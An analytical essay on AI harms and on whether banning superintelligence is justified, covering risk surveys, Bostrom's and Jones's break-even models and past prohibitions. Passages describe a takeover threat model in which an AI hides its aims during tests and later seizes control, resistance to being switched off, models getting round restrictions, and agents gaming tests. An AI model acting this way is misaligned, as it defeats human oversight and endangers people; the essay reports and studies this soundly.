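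Concentrated power is the least tangible of these harms. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. According to xAI, someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. That single edit changed what the chatbot told people around the world. Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy, but a subtler one might have lasted for months. No one has shown that anybody suffered as a result of the incident.

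### Which policies would reach these harms

| Harm | Effect of a ban on superintelligence | Policies more likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after job losses to robots | None, because the robots are ordinary machines | Unemployment insurance, health cover |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Little, because existing models already do the tasks | Subsidised first jobs, retraining, income support |
| Chatbots that harm vulnerable users | Little, because the models involved are far below superintelligence | Age limits, safety tests before release, liability |
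| Police surveillance | None | Privacy law, independent courts, export controls |
| Fraud with faked voices and faces | Little, because the tools are already on sale | Checks by telephone before payment, refunds from banks |
| A company's control over what a chatbot tells people | Some, by limiting how powerful the chatbot could become | Published instructions, competition law |

The actual bills might reach a little further. A court that read the Sanders-Casar clause on deception literally could apply it to many chatbots, and ControlAI's rule on harmful manipulation could restrict new versions of them. A pause would do less for young workers than its supporters might hope. DG Trésor describes firms' use of AI as still modest, so employers could keep replacing beginners with today's models for years after laboratories stopped training new ones.

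Product rules are already more specific than any of the bans. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. But liability works only while the company has money. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million, which would leave little for each family if it were divided among many bereaved families.

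Keeping a person in charge, as most versions of bounded assistance require, would not have helped in Xinjiang. Officials there made the final decisions and used the machine's list to carry out a policy they already wanted. Bans passed by Congress or the British Parliament cannot change that policy.

These harms would also add little to the sum in favour of a ban. If AI caused extra deaths worldwide at the rate that robots might have in the United States, and each victim lost 35 healthy years, the total loss over ten years would be about 20 million, compared with 300 million from everyday harm in the invented example. The figure leaves out most of the suffering in Xinjiang, because DALYs barely measure the harm of imprisonment, but a ban on superintelligence would not have freed the prisoners either.

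### Today's harms as a warning

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that, although superintelligence caused none of this suffering, the record shows how badly companies and governments would handle a more powerful system. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in 2022 and did not stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them until November 2025, after several families had sued. American states had decades to protect workers from the effects of automation, and some still offered very little. A society this slow to respond to chatbots may also be too slow to respond to a system that can resist correction.

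The history since 2024 supports the claim that protection tends to come after the damage, but it also shows that people can learn from damage they survive. Lawsuits, trials and new laws followed the deaths, and California's rules are better because legislators knew what had gone wrong. Learning this slowly is shameful with chatbots, but it could be fatal with superintelligence, because people would get no second attempt after an accident that ended human control.

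However, governments regulate some dangers more strictly than others. They let people buy chainsaws and sue over injuries afterwards, but they require nuclear power stations to get approval before opening. Poor regulation of chatbots is therefore only moderate evidence of how governments would regulate a machine they believed could overthrow them. It is much stronger evidence against relying on companies' promises.

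The warning supports making developers prove that a system is safe before they release it, as Aguirre's version of bounded assistance would. It supports a permanent ban only if regulators could not run such a test honestly and competently, and a government too weak to run the test might also struggle to enforce a ban.

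## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits could justify

Most of the case for banning superintelligence rests on the risk of a future disaster. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the same fear, but in 2026 he calculated that people alive today might gain from building superintelligence even at a very high risk of death.

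### Why superintelligence might kill people

The argument for catastrophe has four steps, beginning with how AI systems are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line. The system can score well for reasons they did not intend, just as a student who only wants to pass may hand in the same exam paper as one who wants to learn.

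Whatever the system pursues, it will probably succeed more often if it has more money and computers and nobody switches it off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. A system much cleverer than people could hide its aims during tests and take control later, perhaps by hacking, persuasion or designing a virus. People might then die because they were in the way, or because the system covered their farmland with power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not get a second attempt.

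Disagreements about each step compound into larger disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 95% likely, given the ones before it, will put the risk at 81%, while someone who thinks each is 50% likely will put it at 6%.

The 2026 incidents in which models got round restrictions to finish a task are some evidence for the second step, but they don't show that a model would kill people to avoid being switched off. Dario Amodei of Anthropic distrusts theoretical predictions of this kind and warns that "clean-sounding stories" about AI often turn out to be wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that if Amodei's experience in the laboratory gives him reason to expect a better outcome, he should explain that reason in detail. This is a fair demand, because the difficulty of predicting AI is not itself a reason to expect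 a good outcome.

The last step is weaker than the others. A system that had taken control might leave people powerless but alive, either because it cared about them slightly or because killing them was not worth the trouble.

### Estimates of the risk

In November 2026 Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models. It asks for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience at a Harvard event. Individual estimates appear in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), in the draft treaty paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*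 (2025), and in the notes to an essay by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Who | Date | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Median 10% | The same |
| Audience at Harvard | Published March 2026 | Median between 40% and 60% | Nearly the same |
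| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic result |
| Dario Amodei | By August 2025 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | By August 2025 | Over 95% | "Doom", which people define differently |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | By October 2026 | About 50% | Extinction, with no time limit given |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

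The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, compared with 3.5% to 15.8% for the language models. The models' agreement is not good evidence that the risk is near 10%, because their answers probably reflect published estimates, as Kauk acknowledges. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, so its high median is weak evidence of what experts or the public think.

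Forecasters think a smaller disaster is much more likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) at 70%. A society could suffer several such disasters without coming close to extinction.

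### Bostrom's break-even risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares should compare an immediate launch with a world where these deaths continue, rather than with safety.

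In his simplest model, people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

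The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. With 40 and 1,400 years left, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The table applies the formula to other life expectancies.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk if life is as good as now | Break-even risk if life is twice as good |
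|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2% | 51% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

If superintelligence added 20 years instead of 1,360, the break-even risk would be about 33%. If it added one year, even the median researcher's 5% estimate would be too high. The last column shows how much the break-even risk also depends on quality of life. On the usual QALY scale, a year in full health already counts as 1, so a healthy person's life cannot become twice as good. Bostrom needs a wider scale on which today's healthy, comfortable lives are still far from the best possible.

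These life expectancies also increase R, the relief that a ban would forgo. In the invented example of a ban's effects, R was 2 billion years of healthy life. On Bostrom's assumptions, if the launch would have succeeded, a permanent ban would deprive 8 billion people of about 1,360 years each, or 11 trillion years in total. For anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, the medical results achieved so far therefore barely affect the calculation.

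The 97% figure also depends on valuing every year of life equally, but some people care less about a year the further away it is. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now and the 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

### How long to wait

Few governments would choose between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall while researchers work on safety. If it starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r, the delay that gives people alive today the most years is

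best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative answer means launching at once. This is equivalent to waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%. Beyond that point, another year's wait would lose more years of life to ordinary deaths than it would save by making the launch safer.

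| Starting risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9 years | Wait 4 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 5 years |

The percentages in the top row are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. Very slow progress favours launching sooner because waiting reduces the risk so little. At a 50% risk and 1% progress, the best choice is therefore to launch at once. Many people would conclude instead that nobody should launch until someone finds a better way to make AI safe.

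Discounting future years lengthens the best delay in this model. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, a 3% discount rate raises it from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. But discounting can shorten the delay if life after a successful launch would be much better, since people would be impatient for it to begin. Bostrom also considers that extra years may lose value as a person gets more of them. Few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and this kind of caution favours waiting longer.

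Giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose, and may not survive a long delay. Bostrom rejects the opposing view that protecting the young matters more because a life is complete at about 70 and extra years add little. He argues that people dislike old age largely for its illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

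His argument from priority is weaker if the poorest people would get the new treatments last, because they would face the risk of extinction from the first day but might wait decades to be treated.

### A short pause late in development

In Bostrom's more complicated models, the best time to pause tends to be after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system, test it for failures under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. He expects this work to progress very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, then slow down. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, it is also better to speed up development beforehand so that this productive period arrives sooner.

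This plan requires someone to stop at the right moment. A company could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but Bostrom admits that the leading companies are only months apart. A government could stop them all, but he worries that a temporary pause might become permanent, or that research might move to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He concludes that his models do not support any particular policy on their own.

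They may still support a pause now more than he intended. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI's Astra could qualify as AGI, the late stage has arguably begun, and the Sanders-Casar pause would come roughly when Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive. The bill's permanent ban would fit his advice only if the starting risk were extremely high and safety research almost useless.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

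In Bostrom's model, only superintelligence can cure ageing. Suppose instead that ordinary research, helped by the AI that a ban permits, would find the same cure in 30 years. At the model's current death rate, 47% of people would live long enough to benefit. The break-even risk for launching superintelligence now would then fall from 97% to 51%. If the cure were only ten years away, it would fall to about 22%. A supporter of bounded assistance could therefore share all of Bostrom's hopes for medicine and still oppose launching now.

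Bostrom partly concedes this. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still decades away. But he tests this possibility as a variation on the model and never estimates how likely it is. This is a serious gap because, depending on the answer, the acceptable risk could fall by half or more.

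The model also leaves out future generations, because Bostrom deliberately uses the person-affecting view. In a 2003 paper, he argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count and waiting makes their existence safer. He has told critics that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible overall position. Exploring one part is reasonable in a philosophy paper, but it means nobody should quote 97% as the risk society ought to accept.

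Bostrom notes that x in the formula can also stand for the share of people a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would therefore pass the test if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would call this mass murder. Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed. Both points are correct, but they also show that a gain in average life expectancy does not by itself justify a launch.

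Heart patients choose to accept the risks of their own surgery, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a blanket prohibition and might be too demanding, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to support the launch. Polls suggest that there is no such majority in the United States.

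Häggström also objects that the model measures people's years and welfare but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks an ordinary person would find it absurd to be offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren might hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument omits people who care about children not yet born, or who simply want humanity to continue.

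Häggström goes too far when he treats the paper as a call for full speed ahead, because its formula gives a delay of nine years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. He also fears that the paper will encourage Amodei to press on with the AI race, although he thinks Amodei is intelligent enough to see its flaws. This fear is more reasonable, because the surgery comparison is much easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

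### Barnett's objection to the usual case for delay

People who do count future generations often assume that utilitarianism obviously favours delay. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay on the standard case for delaying AI, Matthew Barnett argues that their conclusion fits a different kind of disaster. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would prevent every future civilisation, so a small reduction in that risk could be worth more than reaching a good future a few years sooner. But if AI systems killed humanity, they might go on to build a civilisation themselves.

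Barnett compares this to one generation replacing another. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died. But if the main victims are people alive today, they also have a strong interest in the cures that a delay would postpone. He thinks speeding up AI development makes sense for them if they consider extinction fairly unlikely, say below 15%, but not if they consider it more likely than not.

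His argument succeeds against anyone who equates human extinction with the end of all value. It is weaker as a case for speed, because we know too little about AI minds to assume they would be happy. An unsure utilitarian could favour delay just to learn more before making an irreversible choice.

### How much risk extra wealth could justify

Bostrom's high break-even risks come mostly from longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept when AI also makes them richer. His 2023 working paper shows that the answer depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth brings only a limited benefit.

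In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so the left side starts near 6. The right side is 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, which raises the left side. When γ is 1, the left side reaches 10 after 40 years, and people should stop then. They are 55 times richer by that point, but they have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side, so they should not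 start.

Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of launch. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate means raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This matters much more than wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because additional years of life do not lose value the way additional wealth does. The surveyed researchers' median of 5% is almost the same as the break-even risk for growth alone when γ is 2. Someone who accepts that estimate should therefore be nearly indifferent to a launch that only makes people richer, but strongly in favour of one that doubles their lifespan. Someone who accepts Bengio's 20% should reject the first launch but still accept the second.

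Jones also finds that valuing the future more can increase the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, counting the future more heavily lowers the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to 91%. This is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow ever larger. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to double life expectancy.

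Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he notes that many people disagree. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting, which Houlden (2024) added to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

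### When markets build too much AI

Companies decide how much AI to build in response to prices, and are unlikely to consult any of these formulas. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper dated 25 November, models what happens when firms give computing power to AI agents whose aims differ slightly from those of their owners. A software agent, for example, might use some of its computing power to pass tests without writing the software the firm needs.

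Prices restrain this behaviour. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer engineers, so wages fall and the agents' remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Because the agents also pursue profit, they then have less reason to waste more computing power. But the wasted effort increases the chance of an accident that destroys part of the economy's output. The accident would reduce profits without affecting the agents' test scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to them.

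Each investor ignores its own small effect on wages and on the shared risk. In Pinter's main example, investors therefore build more AI than is best for people. Human welfare peaks when AI capacity is about 14% below the market level, and cutting capacity much further would do harm.

The result depends on how strongly wasted effort encourages more waste by raising the shared risk. If one extra unit of wasted effort leads to less than one further unit, the effect dies away and the market builds too much AI. If it leads to more than one, a small increase in AI would improve welfare. The second case probably matters less in practice, because in Pinter's example small errors in agents' expectations would push the economy away from it.

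A reversal can also occur in an economy with two sectors. Suppose one makes devices and the other makes software for them. More AI in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the software agents return to useful work. In 25 of the 27 versions Pinter tested, a small expansion of one sector improved welfare. This benefit disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

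The accident in Pinter's model destroys income but kills no one, so the model cannot show how much extinction risk is acceptable. It gives some support to a modest charge on AI capacity, perhaps only in certain sectors, but very little to a complete ban. The figures are illustrative. When Pinter asked several leading language models for plausible values, their central estimates implied fairly little wasted effort and only a small extra effect from the shared risk.

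### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's formula requires both quality weights to be positive. Jones gives death a value of zero and assumes that life after a successful launch is better. Neither model includes a future in which people stay alive but would rather be dead, even though medicine that could keep a happy person alive for 1,400 years could also keep a prisoner alive that long.

A small chance of prolonged torment can change whether a launch is justified. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 1% chance of condemning everyone to 1,400 years of torment, and an 89% chance of giving everyone 1,400 good years. On average, each person would get 1,246 good years and 14 years of torment, compared with 40 good years without the launch. The launch would be worse than no launch if a year of torment outweighs more than about 86 good years. If the good years and the torment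 each lasted only 60 years, the threshold would be about 22. It is far from obvious that 22 ordinary days, or even 86, would compensate someone for a day of torture.

The 1% figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable way of estimating the real one. Dictators have tortured prisoners for thousands of years, so people face some risk of lifelong torment even without superintelligence. Only the extra risk should count against a launch. But people who hold the strictest suffering-focused views would say that no number of happy years could make up for the worst cases. For them, a launch would be acceptable only if it did not increase the expected amount of extreme suffering.

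Waiting until AI reliably obeys its owners might not reduce this danger much, because a cruel owner could use an obedient system to hold people captive for as long as the medicine lasted.

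## What past prohibitions did to suffering

Nobody has the numbers needed to calculate an acceptable risk, so both sides also argue from history. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence often cite the American prohibition of alcohol, while supporters can point to the treaty against biological weapons. Past bans had very different effects on suffering, largely because of what people used instead.

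### Alcohol in the United States

Between January 1920 and December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Americans turned to smuggled whisky, home-made wine and stolen industrial alcohol. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level and then recovered to 60–70%. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so the two economists inferred consumption from arrests for drunkenness and deaths from drink.

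During the 1920s, the death rate from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes, was about half its pre-war level, but most of the fall came before national Prohibition began. In a 2004 comparison of states, Angela Dills and Miron credited the national ban with a reduction of only 10–20%.

The illegal drink could be deadly. Federal rules required manufacturers to put poisons such as methanol in industrial alcohol, and bootleggers sold it, often without removing all the poison. In 1930 a toxic additive in Jamaica ginger, a cheap medicine that was mostly alcohol, paralysed tens of thousands of people. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka found in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that the death rate from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisonings, fell by 11.6% in cities that allowed alcohol again.

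The evidence on violence is weaker. The recorded murder rate rose during the 1920s, but the government was still adding states to its death records, so figures from different years are hard to compare. In an earlier version of their study of cities, Jacks and colleagues linked repeal to 14.7% fewer homicides, but they left that result out of the later version's abstract.

Repeal also harmed infants. States, and often individual counties, could decide whether to stay dry, so alcohol became legal in different places at different times. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) used these differences to estimate the effect on infant mortality between 1933 and 1939. Mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in neighbouring dry counties, presumably because people crossed the county line to buy it. Nearly 60 of every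 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in those years, so a 4% rise means about two more deaths per 1,000. The estimates imply 26,960 additional infant deaths.

Some of the damage seems to have lasted into later life. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, in *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, compared people born in wet and dry states during the 1930s and found that being born in a wet state raised death rates between 1990 and 2004 by 3.3%.

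Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal probably harmed public health overall, because infant deaths rose by more than poisonings fell. Prohibition, the standard example of a ban that backfired, may therefore have been saving lives by the time it ended. But their studies measure the effect of ending the ban, and introducing it may not have had the opposite effect. Death rates also leave out the people imprisoned and the pleasure that moderate drinkers lost.

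### Nuclear power in Germany and Japan

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate how much electricity each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power.

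The researchers put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, most of it the monetary value assigned to deaths from coal smoke. Their 2019 working paper gave a much higher cost, about $12 billion, and estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. That earlier death count still circulates, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes it.

Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a serious accident would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. At €3–8 billion a year, closing the reactors would pay for itself only if it prevented an accident every 25 to 67 years. About ten reactors had closed by the end of 2017, so the yearly accident risk per reactor would have to be at least 1 in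 670. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000 reactor-years.

Nobody can make the same check for superintelligence. The German result also depends on the order in which the government closed its plants. If it had shut the coal plants first and the reactors later, when wind and solar power could replace more of their output, far fewer people would have breathed coal smoke.

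Japan also stopped its reactors, and power companies burned more imported fuel. The main harm that researchers measured there came from higher electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

The first version of the study, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, went further and estimated that higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The Cato Institute's summary for general readers, which has the same title, compares deaths from cold with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation. Deaths from cold would probably exceed that combined total within four years if the whole country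 resembled the places in the study. The researchers left the claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident out of the published abstract.

The deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths that shutting the reactors might have prevented in future accidents, not with the death toll of the earlier accident, which the shutdown could not undo. About nine-tenths of that toll also came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

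### The short-handled hoe

Farm workers in California used to thin and weed lettuce with a hoe about a foot long, which kept them bent double for shifts of 10 to 12 hours. In 1972 California Rural Legal Assistance, a group of lawyers for the rural poor, asked the state to ban it. According to *This instrument of Torture*, a doctor named Lackner called the hoe "barbaric" at the hearings. One study found that workers who used it were more than four times as likely as others to suffer permanently disabling back injuries.

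Growers predicted that a ban on the short-handled hoe would ruin them. Cry Wolf Project's *The Short-Handled Hoe Hearings* quotes a lettuce grower, Hector de la Vega, who told California's safety board in 1973 that a ban would "absolutely do away with the industry". The state refused to act until workers won *Carmona v. Division of Industrial Safety* in the California Supreme Court in January 1975. It banned the hoe later that year.

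The industry survived, and California still grows most of America's lettuce. The substitute was a four-foot hoe that workers could use standing up, and farms in most other states already used it, according to Google Arts & Culture. Serrano, a former foreman, testified that he had thinned cabbage, broccoli and tomatoes with long hoes in New Mexico. He thought Californian growers liked the short hoe because it gave them more control and let them see when someone was resting.

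The National Farm Worker Ministry's *El Cortito*, citing the National Park Service, reports that back injuries among farm workers fell by 34% after the ban. The doctors' evidence makes a large fall plausible, but the figure comes without dates or a comparison with other states, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

California's ban on the short-handled hoe did not cover stooping itself, so some growers turned to a worse substitute and ordered workers to weed by hand, as the Los Angeles Times' *A Harvest of Confrontation and Suffering* describes. A 1995 bill would have prohibited hand-weeding, but the state did not restrict it until 2004, and even then exempted organic farms. High Country News reports that changes in Californian farming after 1975, when organic agriculture was still tiny, may have undermined the protection workers had won.

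### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose, so vaccine research stays legal.

The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines, employed tens of thousands of people, and Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, but in 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then defectors had described the programme to Western governments, and President Boris Yeltsin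 had admitted it.

A member therefore hid a huge illegal programme for more than fifteen years. The treaty may even have made the programme more attractive, since a country that cheats gains more when its rivals comply. Opponents of an AI ban fear the same thing.

The treaty still achieved something. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear ones, and the convention later turned that decision into a rule that more than 180 countries have accepted. No government now openly claims a right to such weapons, so a general who wants them has to hide the work from foreign scientists, suppliers and most of his own colleagues. Nobody can measure how much suffering this has prevented, so the case for the treaty rests on a judgement about how governments would have behaved without it. That judgement seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is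 much weaker than a count of infant deaths.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Governments have also restricted AI itself. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI addressed the authority's concerns. Economists used the four-week ban to study programmers, because GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code, publicly records their daily activity.

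Within weeks of the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian developers had fallen by about 50% in the first two working days. This figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and releases recovered within days.

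The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), supersedes the first and covers more than 36,000 programmers, over four times as many. It compares programmers' output in Italy and three other countries during the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after, and finds no overall effect. People with newer accounts became slightly more productive, perhaps because they stopped wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers closed fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks). Searches for software that gets round such blocks jumped in Italy, so some people probably never lost access.

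Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole block. During the block, productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, but it did not change significantly among more experienced users.

The longer period does not fully explain the disagreement, since Bonabi and colleagues also found a fall of about 8% in the first week alone. The two teams chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. One mainly measured whether people did any work on a given day, and the other measured how much they did each week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible as substitutes. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither was yet available in Europe, and they seem to be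 right about Bard, which Google launched there in July 2023.

An average loss of around 6% is credible, but the effect on beginners is unresolved. A programmer who writes less code for a month has not necessarily suffered.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had previously applied export controls to AI chips but never to a model. The order covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

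Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, forecast a loss of $12 million an hour. According to Traders Union's *Garry Tan*, he assumed that 5 million programmers cost $90 an hour each, that Fable did 17.8% of their work, and that it made this work 15% more productive. The multiplication is correct, but the 15% figure is a guess about how much better Fable was than the next-best tool.

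In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Fable helped with 82% of the code changes they proposed in those days. During the suspension, they switched mostly to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable.

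With access to Fable, the share of proposed changes that became part of a project within a week rose by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The plausible range runs from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3, so access may have had no effect. The programmers also proposed about as many changes a day during the suspension (5.0) as before the release (4.8) and after Fable returned (5.2). After it returned, they used it for only 27% of their changes, perhaps partly because Anthropic had begun to limit how much Fable use a subscription covered.

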